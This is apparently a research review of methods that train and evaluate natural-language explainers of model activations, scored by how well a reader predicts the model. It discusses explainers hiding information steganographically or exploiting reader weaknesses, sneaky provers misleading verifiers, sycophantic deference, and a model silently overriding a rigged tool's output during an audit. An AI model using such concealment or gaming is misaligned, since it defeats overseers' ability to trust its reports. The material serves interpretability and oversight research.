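People are harder to teach than models. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model after studying only 16 or 32 examples. According to Pruthi and colleagues, the differences between explanation methods weren't statistically significant. In their own study, Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers among three kinds of highlights. Each person saw 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the model's output on 20 without them. Accuracy was 69% after attention highlights, 68% after highlights from LIME, a popular explanation method,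 and 75% after random ones, and these differences weren't significant either. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that these results differ greatly from those with model students. Success with an automated student is therefore not good evidence that people will benefit.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

A capable language model can learn from examples in its prompt, so an evaluator can run a version of the student test without training anything. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this version. The reader, a language model, saw texts with a classifier's labels and explanations of how the classifier worked, then predicted its labels for new texts. The explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the four main readers.

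One reason may be that the reader doesn't need the explanations. Poché and colleagues chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet readers that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a reader has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all its correct labels. The readers apparently misclassified some of the same texts as the classifier did.

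The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. One test involved sorting biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the concept relevant to dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used "scholarship" and "professor", which counted against that class. Readers scored 0.712 with either explanation. Explicitly telling the reader to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

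Poché and colleagues suspect that readers mostly solve the task themselves and make only small adjustments for the explanation. They note that this doesn't prove readers ignore the explanations. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where solving the task directly is harder. A developer who sees no gain on an easy task has therefore learned very little about the explainer.

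Hiding the class names forces the reader to learn from the examples, but an explanation can still leak the names. If surgeons become "Class_0", an explanation that links Class_0 to the word "surgeon" reveals the hidden name. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only revealed the class names, and these beat every real method. They recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden class names. They also recommend choosing more cases where the target makes mistakes, because these distinguish a reader who understands the target from one who merely knows the right answer.

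### How much self-explanations help

Most recent tests use explanations that the target model writes itself. They are relevant to learned explainers because they show what the protocol can detect, and because a learned explainer should outperform the model's own explanations to be worth training.

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes/no questions about short records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, or chose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. In the tests that used ordinary records, the changed input was another real record that differed in at most two features. Five language models served as readers, and the tests used 7,000 pairs of questions. Every tested model's explanations helped readers predict its answers,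 raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removing 11% to 37% of their errors. The average share of errors removed ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on the diabetes dataset.

The type of explanation can matter even more than the dataset. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with sentences about which parts of the input had most influenced the answer. Three target models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered questions about short passages, and the reader, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The next table gives the range of gains across the three targets, based on 1,204 pairs of questions.

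| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| The most influential part, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The most influential word, quoted in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

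Quoting the evidence helped the reader much more than describing it fluently, which suggests that how well an explanation reads is a poor measure of its usefulness. A single word was useless, perhaps because the reader couldn't tell how the target had interpreted it.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may partly be leakage. In one published example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the reasoning already includes this fact, so the reader can easily predict that the target won't answer. Hong and Roth also had the reader predict one model's answers using another model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of its benefit therefore came from information about the passage that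 was also useful for predicting other models.

### Human readers and model readers

An earlier test by the same two researchers included people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge and changed them in seven ways. Language models wrote three sets of changed questions. The other four sets followed rules based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" or replacing a car with a sports car.

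Explanations raised a weaker model reader's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger reader's by about 15. The stronger reader had less room to improve. Without explanations, it correctly answered 62.7% of questions with added background facts, compared with 40.5% for the weaker reader. The weaker reader's score is below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because readers could decline to answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from readers answering more often, not from understanding the target better.

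The 28 human participants gained far less. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions across 700 questions. If explanations had changed 70 predictions, correcting 42 and making 28 wrong, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The participants' average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is a problem because an overseer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will check less and miss more.

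Participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the answer. For example, one participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

The model reader made the same prediction as people on only about 60% of the questions both answered. Model readers are cheap enough to run on thousands of explanations, but they shouldn't replace people until their predictions have been compared with people's on at least a few hundred cases.

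### Explanations of activations in ordinary conversations

None of these tests used an explainer that reads activations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on a released natural language autoencoder, the activation oracles that Karvonen had helped develop, and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

The researchers first built a set of behaviours whose causes they could investigate. An automated investigator looked through a target model's responses to real users, flagged unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompt to see what made the behaviour stop. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to expect a range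 that the code didn't produce.

The reader saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had considered them worth testing. With the autoencoder, the reader could make up to five requests per claim, each for descriptions of up to 32 activations. The next table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the reader always ranked true claims above false ones.

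| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any reader's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was similar for Qwen3-8B and for several limits on how many descriptions the reader could request. On a subset of short conversations, supplying the autoencoder's description of every token didn't help either.

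The descriptions changed the reader's answer on about an eighth of claims, but the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. With the autoencoder, Opus became more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the reader concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the reader had slightly favoured the right answer. The descriptions helped in another case. For a chatbot, Gemma had recommended a model that can't generate text, and none of the descriptions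 suggested that Gemma represented this limitation. The reader correctly inferred that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't change the recommendation.

The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Reconstruction training doesn't specifically reward such statements. Errors probably also contributed, since Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims in texts from what is probably the same explainer.

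Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples. They gave the explanations to five readers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference, while those from the trained models helped the weakest readers but made the strongest less accurate. Training had taught the models to propose specific edits with confidence, and the edits were often wrong. Such advice can still help a weak reader if it is right somewhat more often than the reader's own guesses, but a strong reader that relies on it gets worse.

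### Why the results disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may contrast with those of Mayne and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. When a record has only a handful of features, there are few possible reasons for an answer, and an explanation that names the right feature applies directly to a record in which that feature changes. A real conversation may contain hundreds of details that could have caused a strange response. An explanation has to pick out the right detail, and the target model may not be able to report it.

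The measured gain also depends on the reader's ability. Gains shrank as readers got stronger in Hong and Roth's yes/no test, and became losses with the trained Qwen explanations. A developer who tests an explainer only with a weak reader could easily report a large gain that a more capable auditor would not get. The safest approach is to use several readers, including one at least as capable as whoever will rely on the explanations.

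The baseline may be the main reason the two studies' results differ. In Mayne and colleagues' study, readers in the condition without explanations saw only the answer, so any reasonable argument for it was new information. When the explanations were compared with another model's argument instead, their advantage shrank from about a third of errors to between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points on the same measure. In the study of ordinary conversations, the baseline reader already had the target's full response and could work out its own explanation of the cause. In practice, an explainer of activations has to improve on this stronger baseline, because people who can record a model's activations can usually also read its transcripts.

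The null result may not apply to everything an auditor wants to know. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that they could explain by editing the prompt, but overseers most need help when they can't run such an experiment. The same kinds of tools have helped auditing agents find secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Such secrets tend to leave unusual content in the activations.

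### Predicting the target without describing its reasoning

A reader can predict well from an explanation that gets the target's reasoning wrong. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from cholesterol, but its explanation says it relies on age. If cholesterol rises with age in the test records, a reader who believes the explanation will predict most answers correctly. Records where age changes and cholesterol doesn't would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues have good reasons to prefer real records, since arbitrary edits can create medically impossible patients. But real records contain fewer of the cases that separate two correlated causes, so an evaluator could add some.

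Mayne and colleagues still treat a gain in prediction as a measure of faithfulness, or how well the explanation reflects the way the model decides. Hong and Roth do not make this claim about their results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests. The more cautious position seems right, because much of the gain remains when another model writes the explanation.

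Failed predictions can be more informative than successful ones. GPT-5.2 said it wouldn't swerve to save four men if that meant killing four women, because the numbers were equal and it preferred not to intervene. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved. If it does so consistently, the principle it stated can't be the whole reason for its first answer, even if that principle predicts many other cases. In the study, 6% to 9% of the larger models' explanations led all five readers to the wrong answer, so an average gain can hide a substantial number of seriously misleading explanations.

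An explanation can be true even if it doesn't help the reader predict better. The reader may have already known the answer, or the explanation may be true of the activation but irrelevant to the change the evaluator made. Testing a claim about the target's computation still takes an intervention such as patching.

Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, and they leave open whether the gains would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning. An explainer that reads activations doesn't depend on the target's honesty, so it might do better than a self-explanation for such a model. To test this, a developer would need to compare the two on models that have a reason to hide their reasoning.

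## Training the explainer on the reader's success

A developer who can measure how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions can use that improvement as the explainer's reward. The explainer then earns reward for details that help the reader predict what the target model will do, even if they account for little of the activation's variance. If the target model represents its situation as a test and would behave differently if it didn't, mentioning this could add more to the reward than the rest of the explanation.

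### The objective

Let y be the target's output for an input x, and y′ its output for a changed version x′. The explainer receives an activation from the run on x and writes an explanation z without seeing x′. If p is the probability that the reader assigns to an output, the reward is

log p(y′ | x, y, x′, z) − log p(y′ | x, y, x′).

Suppose the reader gives the correct output a probability of 0.5 without the explanation. An explanation that raises this to 0.8 scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. One that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.92. Averaging the score over several changes to the same input favors explanations that mention whatever would matter across many of them, because the explainer has no information about which change the reader will face.

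With a fixed reader, the second term cancels out in GRPO training, because GRPO compares explanations of the same activation and the term is the same for all of them. It is still useful for measuring progress and for finding cases that the reader can't already predict. If the developer also trains the reader, the goal should be accurate prediction, because a reader trained to increase the difference could do so by predicting badly whenever it has no explanation.

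### Choosing the reader

The recoding argument applies here too, because a reader that learns to undo a recoding makes the same predictions as before. A reader that learns during training can therefore pick up a private code whether it is trained to reconstruct activations or to predict outputs.

A frozen reader can't learn a code, but the explainer can exploit its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frozen reader starts out undecided about whether an edit will change the target's answer, but raises its estimate to 80% whenever the explanation calls something "crucial". If 70% of the edits in the training set do change the answer, an explainer that always writes "crucial" earns an average of

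0.7 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.05

without saying anything about the individual input. Balancing the edits, so that half of them change the answer, would turn this into an average loss of 0.22. But a long training run gives the explainer time to find other words that the reader overreacts to, and the developer may not know what they are.

People already understand ordinary language and are often the readers who matter, but they are slow. A run of 500 steps on the scale of Bazzani and Mossing's produces about a million explanations. At two minutes each, reading them would take over 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. A developer could instead use a model trained to imitate people's predictions, but the explainer could then exploit that model's mistakes.

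People can also be persuaded by an explanation that doesn't help them. In Hong and Roth's study, participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Scoring readers' predictions, rather than their ratings of the explanation, removes the most direct incentive to persuade. Some risk remains, because a persuasive style can still earn reward if the explainer's claims are right more often than wrong.

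### The explainer and the explainee

Commenters in a 2022 online discussion debated a scheme in which an explainer describes in natural language why a model acted as it did, and a second model, the explainee, learns the same task from these descriptions. The proposer hoped that the explainer and explainee would improve together, like the two networks in a generative adversarial network, where one produces fake data and the other learns to detect it.

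A critic asked why the explainer wouldn't just copy the original model's activation. The explainee could then do the task the same way the original does, without anyone learning the reasons behind it. Starting from a pretrained language model might make it easiest to communicate in words, but the critic thought this would give at most a translation into the explainer's own internal language, which would remain unexplained.

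The proposer replied that the explainee would face new tasks without explanations, and that the explainer's reward would depend on how closely the explainee matched the original model on those tasks. Stating the answer to a training task would then be of little use.

This scheme deals with leaked answers better than with copying. An explainee can learn a private code during training, use it to extract information about how the original model works, and then do well on new tasks without any explanation. A length limit helps somewhat, because a few hundred tokens can't hold an exact copy of the vector. But the explainer can still copy the parts most useful to the explainee, and the scheme doesn't require it to use plain language.

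### Scaffold-maximising training

Around the same time, *Learning to Scaffold*, by Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, presented a working system with the same basic test. Its method, Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), starts from Pruthi and colleagues' student test and uses the result to improve the explanations. Each explanation is a set of weights, rather than text, showing how important each word of the input is. SMaT derives these weights from the classifier's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on some words more than others. The classifier in the film-review experiment has 48 attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights, and the explainer learns how much each head should count.

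Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student takes one learning step, in which it tries to match both the classifier's outputs and the explainer's word weights.
2. The student takes a further trial step of the same kind.
3. The method measures how well the student now predicts the classifier on other examples without explanations, and calculates how a small change to the explainer would have altered that result.
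4. The explainer changes accordingly, and the method discards the student's trial step.

The next table gives the median agreement between student and classifier over five students, for different numbers of training reviews.

| Explanations for the student | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
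| Attention, last layer only | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, heads chosen by SMaT | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

A student model given 500 reviews with trained explanations did better than one given 2,000 reviews without explanations. SMaT starts from the average of all heads, so its gain of 8.5 percentage points over that average at 500 reviews came from training.

These students learned alongside the explainer, which never had to start again with a new student, so the scores don't show how much a new student would gain. A private code is less of a concern than it would be with text, because the explainer can only adjust the weights of existing heads. Fernandes and colleagues also found that the trained explanations were closer to the ones people would give. That makes them more plausible, but they might not help people predict the classifier's output any better.

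Step 3 is difficult to apply to written explanations because the calculation requires the student's result to change smoothly with the explainer's parameters, and choosing one word over another breaks that smoothness. With reinforcement learning, a developer would have to teach a separate student from each candidate explanation, or set of explanations, and compare the results. This would take less compute if the student were a language model that learns from examples in its prompt, but such models tend to solve the task themselves instead of learning how the target does it.

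### Explanations that are useful to another model

Other researchers proposed similar rewards to solve a harder problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond and a target model that predicts what the vault's security camera will show. An explainer, which they call a reporter, reads the target's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer.

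An explainer can answer all of those correctly in two ways. A direct translator reports what the target's state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts and reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way no viewer could detect, which is when the owner needs the truth.

Many entrants in an early 2022 contest proposed training the explainer to be useful to a second model, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Suppose a diamond is safe in one situation and gone in another, but the video is identical. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, gives the same answers in both. A direct translator, which reports what the target model knows, gives different answers, so it gives the second model more information. In the most common version,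 the second model had to guess the target's activations, which is also the objective of a natural language autoencoder. In other versions, it had to predict future observations or perform a physical task.

The organisers' first counterexample was steganography, or hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. An explainer can hide information in its choice of synonyms, and also in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 20 such yes/no questions, and the true answer to each is independently "yes" 90% of the time. The true answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in total. An explainer that ignores the truth and uses the answers as a code can send 20 bits, so the second model may do better with false answers than with true ones.

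Some entrants tried to close these channels by allowing only a few possible answers to each question, or by requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied with a harder counterexample, in which the explainer could describe an entire, internally consistent situation that fits the video, and encode its message in its choice of situation. Excluding questions about obviously irrelevant matters, such as the far side of the moon, wouldn't fully prevent this. If the camera may have been hacked, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone hacked it. The organisers weren't sure that an explainer could encode messages this way efficiently, and they gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

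One prize-winning entry made the explainer part of the prediction process. The predicting network could get information about the situation only by asking the explainer questions in natural language, and had to predict the rest of the video from the answers. A human simulator would leave out any information that the target had and people lacked. If good predictions sometimes required such information, training would favour a direct translator. The entrants recognised that the network might get around the restriction by asking for the original input, or by exchanging hidden messages with the explainer. They suggested penalising long answers and unnatural language, though this might make the predictions worse.

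When a reader of the entry raised steganography, one of the entrants replied that a penalty on the entropy of the answers, roughly how unpredictable they are, would discourage arbitrary variation. In the example with 20 questions, the penalty would be 20 bits for the code and 9.4 for the true answers. But the explainer could use a different code in which 90% of the answers are "yes", as they are in the true answers. The penalty would then be the same, and the explainer could use the 9.4 bits to send whatever information helps the second model most. The entrant conceded that simple penalties don't solve the general problem.

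Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also identify questions about variables hidden from the questioner as especially difficult when designing an honest system. For an explainer of activations, these variables include the target's plans. Training on reader success can reward a claim about a plan if the claim helps the reader predict behaviour, but it can't favour the true claim if several false ones would help equally.

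### Scoring an explanation by what people do with it

Imitative generalisation uses people as the readers. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains it with photographs of dogs. The labellers don't know the breeds, and every husky in the labelled set is on snow. An ordinary classifier might learn to call a dog a husky if the lower half of the picture is white, and then fail on huskies on grass.

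The method instead searches for written instructions z that maximise

log prior(z) + sum over labelled examples of log p(label | image, z).

The prior measures how plausible people find the instructions, and p is the probability that a person following them assigns to the correct label. People then use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model trained to imitate these people labels the rest. Asking people to judge every candidate set of instructions would take too long, so the search uses other models that learn to predict people's judgements.

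Suppose one candidate explanation is that a husky is large, fluffy and wolf-like, and another is to look for white pixels. Using made-up numbers, let their log priors be −5 and −20, and let people who follow them assign the right label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, respectively.

| Labelled photographs | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 − 10.5 = −15.5 | −20 − 1.0 = −21.0 |
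| 1,000 | −5 − 105.4 = −110.4 | −20 − 10.1 = −30.1 |

The sensible instructions win with 100 photographs, but with 1,000, the white-pixel rule's small advantage on each photograph adds up and outweighs its implausibility. People's sense of plausibility therefore protects against a bad rule only if they find it extremely implausible or it predicts no better than the good one.

Readers of the proposal doubted that people could judge plausibility well enough. Richard Ngo pointed out that people are bad at this even for simple statements, and that a long set of instructions contains many interacting claims. Barnes replied that people would have AI assistance, and might only need to judge whether a change made the instructions more or less plausible. Ngo also asked how the method differed from training a model to predict well and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes answered that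 such training doesn't tie the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people use the explanation to make the predictions.

An explainer could use the same approach if developers replaced the correct labels with the target model's outputs. The instructions would then help readers predict what the target model does. But instructions that help with prediction may still misdescribe the model's computation. The search can also exploit the models that stand in for people, which are frozen or change slowly.

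Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The instructions that lead to the best predictions may describe the world in unfamiliar terms, without concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People could follow them and predict the camera's video correctly without knowing whether the diamond was safe. Instructions that keep the familiar words but change their meaning could be even worse, because people might not notice the change. The swapped code for dogs and recipes has the same fault.

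### Prover-verifier games

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model trained to write for a model reader also writes well for people. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The sneaky role gave the verifier practice at detecting deception.

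People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement is encouraging because these people had not trained with the prover. The decline shows that a prover that learns to mislead a model can also mislead people, so agreement between different readers doesn't prove they are right.

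The game also differs from explaining a model's computation. Anyone with the answer key can check a solution, however the prover found it. An explainer has to describe how the target model reached its output, and there is usually no answer key for that.

### Counterfactual simulation training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) is the most direct recent test of rewarding explanations for the reader's success. Hase and Potts reward a model's chain of thought if it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. The same model is both target and explainer, so training can change its answers as well as its reasoning. The reader is another language model, which is prompted but not trained.

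In their main setting, the researchers add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The changed question is the same question without the cue. To predict the answer, the reader has to work out from the reasoning whether the cue made a difference. The cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time, so a reader that always said "no difference" would be right in 65% of cases. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts use the score

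√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised),

which is 0 for such a reader.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model answers each question with and without the cue.
2. The reader predicts the answer without the cue, once with the model's reasoning and once with only its original answer.
3. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence correctly. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the reader predicts correctly.
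4. The model trains to make the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable, with weights that depend on whether the reasoning helped or harmed the reader compared with the answer alone.

Training on 1,000 questions per dataset, or 640 for legal questions, raised the score by 31 to 48 percentage points on the four datasets in the main experiment. One of these datasets tests whether one sentence follows from another. On it, the reader detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, while wrongly reporting influence in less than 3% of the other cases. Predictions from the answer alone hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

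In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer yes, but would change its answer to match the user's opinion. It still deferred to the user. The reward doesn't discourage deference, but it encourages the model to admit it.

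Asking the model for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training it. After training, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher than with the best prompt, even though one of the prompts described the test in detail. Hase and Potts also compared their rewriting step with reinforcement learning that only samples and scores the model's own reasoning.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
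|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on cues not used in training | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length of reasoning, initially 137 words | 133 words | 187 words |

Nearly all the rewrites succeeded, probably because the researchers knew that a good explanation of these cases should include whether the cue mattered. At most 70–80% succeeded for a second set of changed questions, which a language model had written more freely.

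On those questions, the improvement was also far smaller, at about 2 points, even though Hase and Potts selected cases where the reader and the model disagreed about the answer, so the reader would need the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the reader improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no improvement on general-knowledge questions. An explainer for a frozen target can't earn reward by making the target more predictable, which is a good reason to keep the explainer separate from the target.

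The score improved much less when cues argued against an answer instead of for it, rising from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary cues. Hase and Potts suspect this is partly because language models have difficulty with negation. They also found that training on cues didn't help with the freely written questions, or vice versa. The model seems to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to explain itself in general.

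The main experiments measure success with the same reader that supplied the reward. Statements such as "I will adjust my response" are plain English, so other readers would probably benefit too, but a developer should test that. The method also directly optimises the chain of thought, which developers have good reason to avoid if they use it to catch misbehaviour. Applying the reward to a separate explainer would avoid training the target's own reasoning. It might also correct a weakness of the natural language autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues tested, whose descriptions hardly ever linked the relevant part of the prompt to the behaviour.

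### A training procedure with held-out readers

No available reader is immune to codes, exploitation and persuasion, so a developer needs some readers that play no part in the reward.

1. Choose two or more training readers from different model families. Keep at least one reader from another family for monitoring, and one more for a single test at the end.
2. Divide the inputs into training and test sets. Keep all changed versions of an input in the same set, and include many cases that the readers get wrong without help.
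3. Train the explainer on the average reward from the training readers, with a KL penalty to keep the text readable.
4. Every 100 steps, measure how much the explanations improve the training readers and the monitoring reader on the test set.
5. Refresh the training readers at the same intervals. Replace a frozen reader with a different one, or change its prompt. Return a learning reader to a version that has never seen the explainer's text.
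6. Stop when the training readers keep improving and the monitoring reader doesn't. Go back to the checkpoint from before their results diverged.

The refresh in step 5 also tests where the gain came from. If the gain drops sharply when a fresh copy replaces a learning reader, the old copy had probably learned a private code. If it drops sharply when one frozen reader replaces another, the explainer had probably been exploiting the old reader's errors.

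The next table shows an invented run with 2,000 test cases. Each figure is the gain in percentage points over predictions without explanations.

| Step | Training readers | Monitoring reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 |
| 200 | 11 | 8 |
| 300 | 14 | 8 |
| 400 | 17 | 6 |

The developer should use the checkpoint from step 200. The 3-point gap then could be harmless familiarity with the explainer's style, but after that the training readers gain another 6 points while the monitoring reader gains nothing. If the explanations change whether a prediction is right in a fifth of cases, each of the monitoring reader's gains has a standard error of about 1 point. A single flat result could be noise, so it makes sense to wait for the next result, at step 400, before stopping.

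Choosing a checkpoint by the monitoring reader's score slightly inflates that score, so step 1 reserves another reader for the final test. That test should also include, as a control, explanations that a capable model writes from the transcript alone.

If people will use the explanations, they should take part in the final test as well. If they predict 200 cases with explanations and 200 without, at two minutes each, the test takes about 13 hours of their time, compared with 33,000 hours if they were used throughout training. The standard error is about 3 points, which is too large to choose between similar checkpoints but small enough to show whether a 15-point gain for the models is close to zero for people.

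## Using the explanations to audit a model

An audit often starts when the target model does something that nobody can explain. Auditors read explanations of the activations around that behaviour to get ideas about its cause. Many claims in the explanations are false, so auditors need support from another method before they treat an idea as a finding.

### From a strange reply to its cause

One such case was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replying in Russian. In one transcript, a distressed user had mentioned vodka, and the obvious guess was that this word had triggered the Russian reply.

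An auditor first needs an explainer for a suitable layer. The developer has usually already chosen the layer, because an explainer works only on the layer it was trained on, and covering another requires another expensive training run. Bazzani and Mossing extended the method so that an explainer can combine information from several layers, and they report that their extensions improved results on auditing tasks.

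The auditor then has to choose which tokens to explain, since explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* studied this choice with 4.7 million explanations of transcripts involving concealment or prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in text that the model reads. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens produced an explanation about the threat nearly as often as explaining all of them. For a 10,000-token transcript, explaining 5% means generating about 250,000 tokens of explanation instead of 5 million. A ranker that used only the structure of the chat usually chose better tokens than signals from the model's computation did. But the benefit depended on the task, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what the threat is can't tell whether the chosen 5% contains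 it.

The tokens useful for explaining the Russian reply came before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations for recurring themes and found references to Russian even before the word "vodka". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, which ruled out the obvious guess that "vodka" had caused the Russian reply.

They then counted the names of languages in explanations from five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. An explainer that was simply prone to mentioning foreign languages would have named the wrong ones too.

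The model seemed to repeatedly infer that the user's real first language was something other than English, without good evidence in the prompt. The researchers suspected that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can predict the response better if it detects faint traces of the original language in the English prompt. The researchers later found data that matched this description.

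This is strong support because the data existed independently of the explainer and can't share its mistakes. The evidence doesn't quite prove that the data caused the replies. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test this more directly.

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who read only the explanation for that token could easily have concluded that the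 model had planned to deceive.

The researchers checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's result did. This supports the claim about the early calculation, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead the user.

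### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried the kind of editing test that Šekrst and Geld recommend, on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and explanations at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The test went as follows:

1. Rewrite the explanation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
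2. Have the reconstructor produce one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one.
3. Subtract the first from the second to get a vector Δ. Any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out.
4. Add this vector, rescaled, to the target's real activation h at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet. This is called steering.

The steered activation is

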